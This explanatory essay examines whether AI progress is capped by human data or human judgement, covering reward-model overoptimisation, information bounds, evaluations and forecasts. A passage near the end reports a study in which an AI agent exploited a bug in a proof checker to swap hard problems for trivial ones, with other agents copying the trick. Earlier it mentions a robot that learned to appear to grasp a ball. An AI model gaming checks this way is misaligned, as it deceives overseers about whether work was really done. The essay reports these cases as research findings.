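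Stronger "student" models nearly always outperformed the weaker "teacher" models that labeled their training data. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, which was released four years earlier, typically recovered about half of the gap between the teacher's performance and GPT-4's performance when trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues then changed the training to reward the student for keeping its own confident answers even when they contradicted the teacher's labels. For the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent.

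The results were worse on the other two tasks. On chess puzzles, students of the weakest teachers recovered almost none of the gap, while those with teachers closer to their own level recovered more than 40 percent. Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the last and each labelling examples for the next, helped. The third task, predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, is the closest of the three to how developers use human ratings. Students usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap there and almost never more than 20 percent.

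Burns and colleagues think the students did well because they had already learned much of what they needed in pretraining, so the labels only had to show them which task to perform. Larger students also copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did, which suggests that one model's mistakes can be hard for another to learn.

The students did learn some of their teachers' errors, however. When the teacher was much weaker, the student's accuracy on the preference task rose at first, then began to fall before training had gone through all the labels once. With unlimited labels, simple training should produce a perfect copy of the teacher, so the student would be no better than the teacher. More data therefore helps when the errors are random, but can hurt when the student is learning to imitate a teacher's consistent errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*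 (2025) derives bounds on the student's error that also suggest using better teachers and training less on their labels.

The comparison with human teachers is imperfect. The student models had been trained on a lot of competent human work on similar tasks, but no such text exists for tasks that nobody can do. Their training data also contained far more about how people think than about how small language models work, so they may imitate human mistakes more easily than those of a small model.

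### Training against an imitation of the raters

Ratings create a different problem from labels because they train the model to score highly rather than to copy an answer. If raters undervalue a good strategy, training makes the model less likely to use it. For this reason, Silver and Sutton expect reliance on human judgement to limit how capable a model can become.

Developers rarely have people rate every answer during training, because it would take too long. They collect comparisons between pairs of answers and train a second network, called a *reward model*, to predict which answer people will prefer. The usual formula gives answer i, with score rᵢ, a probability of

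1 / (1 + e^(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)))

of beating answer j. This is the Elo formula on a different scale, with answers in place of chess players. The language model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far a language model can be optimised against a reward model before its answers get worse. Measuring this with human raters would have been too expensive, so they treated one large reward model's scores as the true quality of every answer. They trained smaller reward models on labels from the large one, then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the large model's scores rose and then fell, while the smaller model's scores kept rising.

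The simplest way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. The distance between this procedure and the original model depends only on n:

d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

and Gao and colleagues found that the true quality, measured from the original model's average, follows

quality = d × (α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. This has its maximum at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best choice is to generate about 147 answers, and by roughly 24 million the whole gain has disappeared. Gao and colleagues found the formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

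They suggest two reasons for the curve. The first is luck. Suppose a score equals true quality plus an independent random error, both normally distributed and equally variable. An answer that scores four points above average is then, on average, only two points better in quality, because half of its lead is error. Luck makes the gains in quality smaller than the scores suggest, but it can't make quality fall. The second reason, unfamiliar answers, probably explains the fall. A reward model may have learned from ordinary examples that longer answers are better, and a language model trained to raise its score then writes answers far longer than any of those examples.

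Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in newer methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

The judge in this experiment was right by definition, so its errors can't explain the decline. The result shows that training can go wrong well before it reaches the limits of the raters' judgement. Real raters can also err by choosing an answer that only looks right, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball.

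Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much more comparisons can help. In their mathematical model, answers vary in quality with standard deviation σ, and the average gain from M comparisons cannot exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K limits how far training may move the language model from its starting point (corresponding to d²), and p is the share of answers relevant to a given question. With p = 1 and no tight limit on K, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the bound by 37 percent, from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ. This model has no fixed ceiling, but progress becomes extremely slow.

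They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and smaller models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as its imitators. The best true quality they could reach grew roughly with √(log M). This held when they added random errors that reversed about a third of the comparisons, which again suggests that random errors are the less serious kind. For the smallest imitator, however, a curve in log M fitted almost as well. They propose testing with human preferences as a next step.

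### The argument from information

A more general argument holds that no training method can get round the raters' ignorance. *Mutual information*, written I(A; B), is the number of bits by which knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. Let Y be the truth, S the human labels or ratings, and Θ a model that learns about Y only from S. Then

I(Y; Θ) ≤ I(Y; S)

If raters give a correct proof and a persuasive wrong one the same score, no training program can distinguish the two using those scores alone. This follows from the data processing inequality, a standard theorem.

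Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, turned the inequality into a minimum error. Suppose that what people want is one of M equally likely things, and that their feedback carries at most C bits about which one. In the simplest case, a system guesses wrong with a probability of at least

1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

With 1,024 possibilities and 4 bits of feedback, this is 50 percent. Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot overcome the limit while C stays fixed. That is a strong condition, because labels from independent raters normally raise C until only the raters' shared errors remain.

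Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, derived a similar error floor in six branches of theory. His main theorem has three important conditions:

1. Everything the system learns about the truth during training comes through the human signal.
2. With enough data, training finds the model that fits the human signal best.
3. Any model that fits the human signal best is further from the truth than the best available model, by at least some amount γ.

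Under these conditions, the system's error stays at least γ above the lowest achievable error, however much data or computing it gets.

The third condition nearly assumes the conclusion, so the main remaining question is when that condition is true. It can be true when errors are shared, but it is false when they are evenly spread, because the model that best fits the noisy digit labels is also the most accurate one. Yet Rodriguez Dominguez lists labelling noise as one of three sources of the floor, along with distorted preferences and the loss of detail when people put judgements into words. In one of his six versions, he also draws too strong a conclusion, that training on ratings must fall short whenever raters are more biased about some answers than others. The best answer still gets the highest rating if raters happen to overrate it most.

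A system with an error floor can still outperform its human raters, because the floor is measured against the correct answers rather than human performance. If each rater is wrong 10 percent of the time and the floor is 2 percent, the system can be much more accurate than any of them.

His experiments add little evidence. On school mathematics problems, scores based on human preferences picked the correct one of two solutions 69.6 percent of the time. This rose to 98.3 percent when the answer key counted for half the score and to 100 percent when it counted for all of it, a result that was guaranteed because the key defines which solution is correct. On real preference data, the reward models chose the preferred answer less than half the time, which is worse than chance, so their errors are weak evidence about the quality of human ratings.

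### Getting information from elsewhere

The theorem is more useful for showing what a developer can change. A unit test breaks the first condition because its result depends on what the program does, not on what a rater thinks of it. So do thermometer readings in a weather archive, or a document that the system looks up and its raters have never read. Rodriguez Dominguez accepts this and shows that the floor disappears if the outside signal is enough to determine the truth. He counts human-written text as part of the human signal, but text also records measurements, as Brahe's journal did for the position of Mars, so that signal may contain much that no rater knows.

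Search is harder to fit into the argument because it works out the consequences of what the system already has, without adding new facts. In the usual sense of information, AlphaZero had almost nothing to learn beyond the rules of chess and a short training program, yet it ended up with a large network full of chess knowledge.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace the puzzle to an assumption in the theory. The data processing inequality assumes a learner with unlimited computing power, which would see every consequence of the rules of chess at once. A real learner has to work them out, and each one can tell it something it couldn't have predicted. To measure this, Finzi and colleagues consider all programs P that can predict the data within a time limit, and choose the one that minimises

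length of P + average of log₂(1/P(x))

where P(x) is the probability the program gives to the data x. The length of the chosen program is the *epiplexity*, the amount of structure a learner with that much time can extract. The second term is what still looks random to it.

One experiment used rows of black and white cells that change step by step, where a simple rule sets each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Language models had to predict the row 48 steps ahead. With rule 15, they quickly learned all there was to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress because the outcome looked random to them. With rule 54, they kept improving as they found more patterns. The three rules are equally short, so computation alone had created very different amounts of learnable structure.

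Computation can therefore supply some of what raters miss. For example, it can reveal a gap in a proof that every rater overlooked, because the gap follows from what is on the page. But if neither the data nor known biology settles whether a new drug lowers blood pressure, more computation can't answer the question. Epiplexity measures only the amount of structure, and Finzi and colleagues stress that this structure may not help with a given task.

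### Office work and difficult diagnoses

Epoch AI has tried to measure how well models do work that has no answer key. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from graphic design to short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Its researchers judged the results by the standards they apply to their colleagues. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. It also points out that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade.

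In a second round in November, no model met the employee standard on any task. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82, although the two were about level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in about a month. Two Claude models worked at a contractor's level when analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a concern for developers who use models as raters.

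Microsoft AI reports very different results in medical diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence*, from October 2026, describes a study the company had published in *Science*, in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time and the physicians, who could use reference materials, 36 percent. On more typical emergency cases, it reports 80 percent for the system and 47 percent for the physicians.

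Unlike the diagnoses, Epoch's tasks had no known answers, but its graders still easily recognised better work than the models produced. Something other than the judge limit therefore held the models back. Hong and colleagues mention that the tasks require gathering context and using tools. A lack of automatic checks in training may also have slowed progress on such work, but the scores can't show that.

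The two studies also used very different human standards. Microsoft compared its system with generalists on unusually hard cases, many of which would normally go to a specialist, while Epoch compared models with people who do the tested jobs every day. Researchers can score a system against a known diagnosis, but the score doesn't show whether training on such answers made the system good. Isolating the effect of checks would require training the same model on the same tasks with and without them. The two studies do show that a system can far outperform professionals on problems with definite answers while the best models still fall short of ordinary professional standards elsewhere.

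If small models are a fair substitute for human raters, the claim that a student can't be more accurate than its teacher's labels has *failed* where the student had useful knowledge from pretraining. Silver and Sutton's claim about human judgement has *held so far* for work that only people can assess, but partly because it is hard to refute. If a model gave better business advice than any expert could recognise, expert graders would mark it down, and only the results of following it could show that they were wrong.

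## Ceiling claims made now

Richard Sutton, whose learning method trained TD-Gammon, told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that transferring knowledge from people to machines had reached its limit. 金 (2026) gives two reasons in *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*, a Chinese news report on the talk. Developers have used up many of the good data sources (a supply limit), and the approach cannot generate new knowledge (a coverage limit). Sutton added that language models have no goals. They learn to behave like people and get no reward, so they can't judge whether their actions were good.

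That describes a base model better than the products of 2026, which developers also train by reinforcement learning. Sutton probably meant his claim about new knowledge to cover only next-word prediction and fine-tuning by human experts, since he cited AlphaProof, which learned from its own proofs, as a success for the approach he prefers. Nobody has properly tested that narrower claim. If he meant language models in general, the claim was already wrong, because an OpenAI model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture two months earlier.

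### Learning that does not stop

Sutton's other, newer complaint is that developers fix a language model's weights before releasing it, even if they trained it by reinforcement learning. The released model can read documents and keep notes, but its network no longer changes. In July, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want to do this on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses.

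Sutton and Javed base this on the "big world hypothesis". Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises it as the view that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it is always approximate and needs constant correction. They call synthetic data "a big mistake" for the same reason. Synthetic data worked extremely well for AlphaGo Zero, but the rules of Go are a perfect simulator of the game. The objection applies only where a simulator leaves something out, as any simulator of a company or a city must.

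Sutton also estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so no result could contradict that estimate. He is more definite about *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, calling it "totally curable". The limit he sees therefore applies to models that stop learning, not to neural networks in general.

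Oak Lab's name resembles OaK (Options and Knowledge), a design that Sutton presented at the same conference. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026) explains that an OaK agent sets its own subproblems, learns a skill for controlling each feature of the world that matters to it, and plans with those skills instead of single movements. Sutton admitted that he can't build it yet, and said human-level AI might take 5, 10 or even 20 years. NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports that in June 2025 he expected superintelligent agents to take several decades and called language models a "momentary fixation". The two estimates concern different milestones, so he may not have changed his mind.

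### Silver's company

David Silver, who co-wrote the 2025 essay with Sutton, left Google DeepMind and launched Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, reports that the company intends to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning and that it raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, Europe's largest seed investment ever. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that Google will supply the computing.

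Silver's ceiling claims, about imitation and human judges, are in the essay. His company, Ineffable, is a bet on one method, not a prediction that others will stall. If it succeeds, it will show that learning from experience was enough, but companies that start from human text might have got there too. Three of his six cofounders had worked with him on AlphaStar, which depended on human games. A good test would be whether Ineffable gets further without human data than its rivals do with it.

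### Text as too thin a source

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that text carries too little of what people know about the world. At an Nvidia conference in March 2025 he compared a language model with a small child. A typical model had trained on 30 trillion tokens of about 3 bytes each, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person more than 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second:

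16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

So the child has taken in as much through the eyes alone. LeCun concluded that training on text will never produce human-level AI.

The arithmetic is correct, but a byte of video and a byte of text are hard to compare, because most of what the eye sends is nearly the same as what it sent a moment before. LeCun replies that this repetition is what lets a system learn to predict. But people born blind receive far fewer bytes and reason as well as anyone, which suggests that counting bytes exaggerates how much intelligence depends on vision. The claim also covers only text, while the leading companies now train on images and video too.

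At Davos in January 2025, LeCun made a related prediction that within five years nobody sensible would use current kinds of language models as the central part of an AI system. This is a prediction about what developers will choose, which depends on price and habit as well as the models' ability, but anyone can check it in 2030.

### Borrowed concepts

Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind has proposed a different data-related reason for a plateau, the *abstraction barrier*. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a DeepMind report he co-wrote, explains the idea. People formed concepts such as force by observing the world and testing their ideas against it. A model trained on human writing receives those concepts ready-made and can recombine them, but on this hypothesis it cannot form a new one by computation alone. Lerchner thinks forming new concepts requires an agent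 with experience of the world.

The report's thought experiment resembles the one about 300-year-old physics in Silver and Sutton's essay. It involves a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with all the scientific content dating from before Newton. The report says such a model probably couldn't reason its way to general relativity. Nobody can run the experiment in that form, because people before Newton didn't write trillions of tokens. A small model trained on the surviving books might fail simply because it had too little text.

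The new code in OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is evidence against a broad version of the barrier, but it is little evidence against the narrower version about concepts drawn from physical observation. Even if the barrier exists, Genewein and colleagues expect it to cap only individual systems, somewhere near human level, and think large groups of them could still go far beyond that.

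### Those who expect no such limit

In the essay *What comes after AGI?* (19 November 2026), Genewein describes four paths from human-level AI to superintelligence: scaling up models and data, new technical paradigms, better coordination among agents, and AI that improves AI. The DeepMind report covers the same four paths and discusses what might block them. It accepts that good text may run out this decade and that pretraining alone will not reach even human level, but says the shortage will probably slow progress and is not a fundamental obstacle.

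The main reason is a loop like AlphaZero's, in which developers train each new model on answers that the previous one improved with extra computing time. Simulators and agents that act in the world also produce more data when they get more computing power. Computing power per dollar grows by an estimated 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms triple what each unit of computing can do. Together, these increase effective computing power about 11-fold a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to ten. Ten years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion, enough to run more copies of each of today's AI systems than there are people.

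This is a good argument that data need not run short, but it is weaker on whether the extra data would be good, because something has to judge which answers are improvements. The report calls this the *evaluation problem* and lists it among the most plausible practical barriers to AI improving itself. This problem combines the judge limit with the problem of weak tests.

Others are more confident that AI can keep improving. DeepMind researchers wrote in a 2025 safety paper, quoted by The Decoder, that they "do not see any fundamental blockers" that would hold AI at human level. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought thinks data bottlenecks would not stop AI from rapidly improving its own algorithms, according to the group's episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). The episode also argues that the data needed to settle such questions is held inside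 AI companies and should be public. The tagline of Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, is "We're nowhere near the ceiling", a claim that is hard to test.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcast host Patel (2026) says he expects superintelligence by 2030. He has also argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive at work as a result, so he shares much of Sutton's diagnosis but doesn't expect the problem to last. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a narrower disagreement. Daniel Kokotajlo gives a probability above 50 percent that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Ege Erdil gives about 20 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. A late date doesn't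 imply a ceiling, and people can expect slow progress for reasons unrelated to training data.

The table sorts the main claims. The last column is a restatement in testable form, and the people named have not agreed to it.

| Claim | Limit | Method covered | Date or level given | Restatement: what would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton: human data has reached its limit | Supply | Prediction of human text, expert fine-tuning | Already reached; no level | By 2029, a model trained only this way clearly beats the best such model of mid-2026 |
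| Sutton: it yields no new knowledge | Coverage | The same | None | Such a model proves an important open theorem |
| Sutton: learning must continue | Coverage, as the world changes | Any model with fixed weights | None | By 2031, such a model does an office job for a year as well as a person hired the same day |
| Silver: human judges cap performance | Judge | Training on human ratings | None | A model trained on ratings alone gives advice that works better than its best raters' advice |
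| LeCun: text is too thin | Coverage | Training on text alone | Human level; no date | A text-only model learns unfamiliar physical tasks as readily as a person |
| Lerchner: concepts are borrowed | Coverage | Training mainly on human writing | One system, near human level | A model given old texts and raw measurements forms a concept missing from the texts |
| Genewein and colleagues: data shortage is a friction | Denies a lasting supply limit | All current methods | None | Models stall for three years for lack of data while computing keeps growing |

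### How 18 months of forecasts turned out

If ceiling claims keep failing, one might expect forecasts of AI progress to have been too low in general. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked this for the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters underestimated progress most, along with the public. AI experts did better but were still too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18. He scored himself too, and some of the misses were large:

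| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd, more bullish than most | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (contest programming) | Todd, well above the average of every group | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
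| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers (median) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Not every forecast was too low. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or GDP by now, and Todd's median forecast for company revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may prove too high. Overall, events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers thought wildly aggressive.

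Other reviews had mixed findings. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also found that people in a 2022 tournament had underestimated language models, superforecasters most of all. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* judged the median forecasts in another survey to be mostly good. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. Todd's forecast was 32 percent for a full year later, which shows how much forecasts depend on who makes them and when. The survey's biggest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 points too low. A later correction to the results widened the miss on OSWorld, a test of computer use, from about 6 points to nearly 13.

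All these reviews measure underestimation, and a belief in training-data ceilings is only one possible cause of it. Todd gives two other causes for his own errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores grow. On the curve he now uses, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20, so he should not have expected a score of 10 to rise only to 12 in the next step. Neither mistake concerns training data, and revenue is even further removed from it.

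One of his misses did involve a ceiling argument. He had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by the end of 2027, partly because he thought there might be a large gap between hard problems with known answers and new insights. This is a mild form of the coverage limit. Finding out how common such reasoning was would require reading the explanations that forecasters wrote at the time.

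### Extrapolating from tasks with a check

Sceptics can accept all of this and still expect a ceiling elsewhere. Games, proofs and contest programs are easy to check automatically, so a model can make millions of attempts and learn from the results. Progress on these tasks is weak evidence about managing a team or judging a legal strategy, because nobody can score a million attempts at those. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point when they discuss the abstraction barrier. On their view, models have probably saturated benchmarks so quickly because the benchmarks cover knowledge that people have already defined and can verify. The models' shortfall on Epoch AI's own office work is consistent with this objection.

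The reply is that people keep building checks for tasks that used to lack them. Research mathematics is the best example. Experts used to take months or years to check a long new proof, and few of them wrote proofs that a computer could verify. Now models write the formal version. Genewein and colleagues suggest ways to create more checks, such as having one AI system set problems for another or having systems compete in zero-sum games.

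This reply is weakened by the risk that a new check is unsound, because a capable system will find the fault. The DeepMind report describes a 2026 study by Davide Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. When the problems got too hard, one agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and the trick soon spread to others. Some agents objected, tried to warn the organisers and staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. If this can happen in mathematics, a hastily built check for business advice would probably fare worse.

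The other weakness is that some results arrive too slowly. AlphaGo Zero got millions of game results in three days. A company that ran 1,000 year-long drug trials at once would get 1,000 results a year, however much computing it had. The trials may be sound tests, but they give far too few rewards for the kind of training that worked in Go. A simulator could supply more, but Sutton's objection would then apply, because the simulator may leave out whatever makes the drug fail.

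The evidence so far supports the reply for work that a computer can formalise or run, but it supports the objection for much other work. Two of Erdil's predictions for 2027 bear on the dispute, though he did not make them for that purpose. He expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the online game shop, and robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed. A video game usually shows who has won, but somebody has to build a check for a well-folded shirt. If AI masters the games but robots still can't fold laundry at that speed, the sceptics will have a better case.
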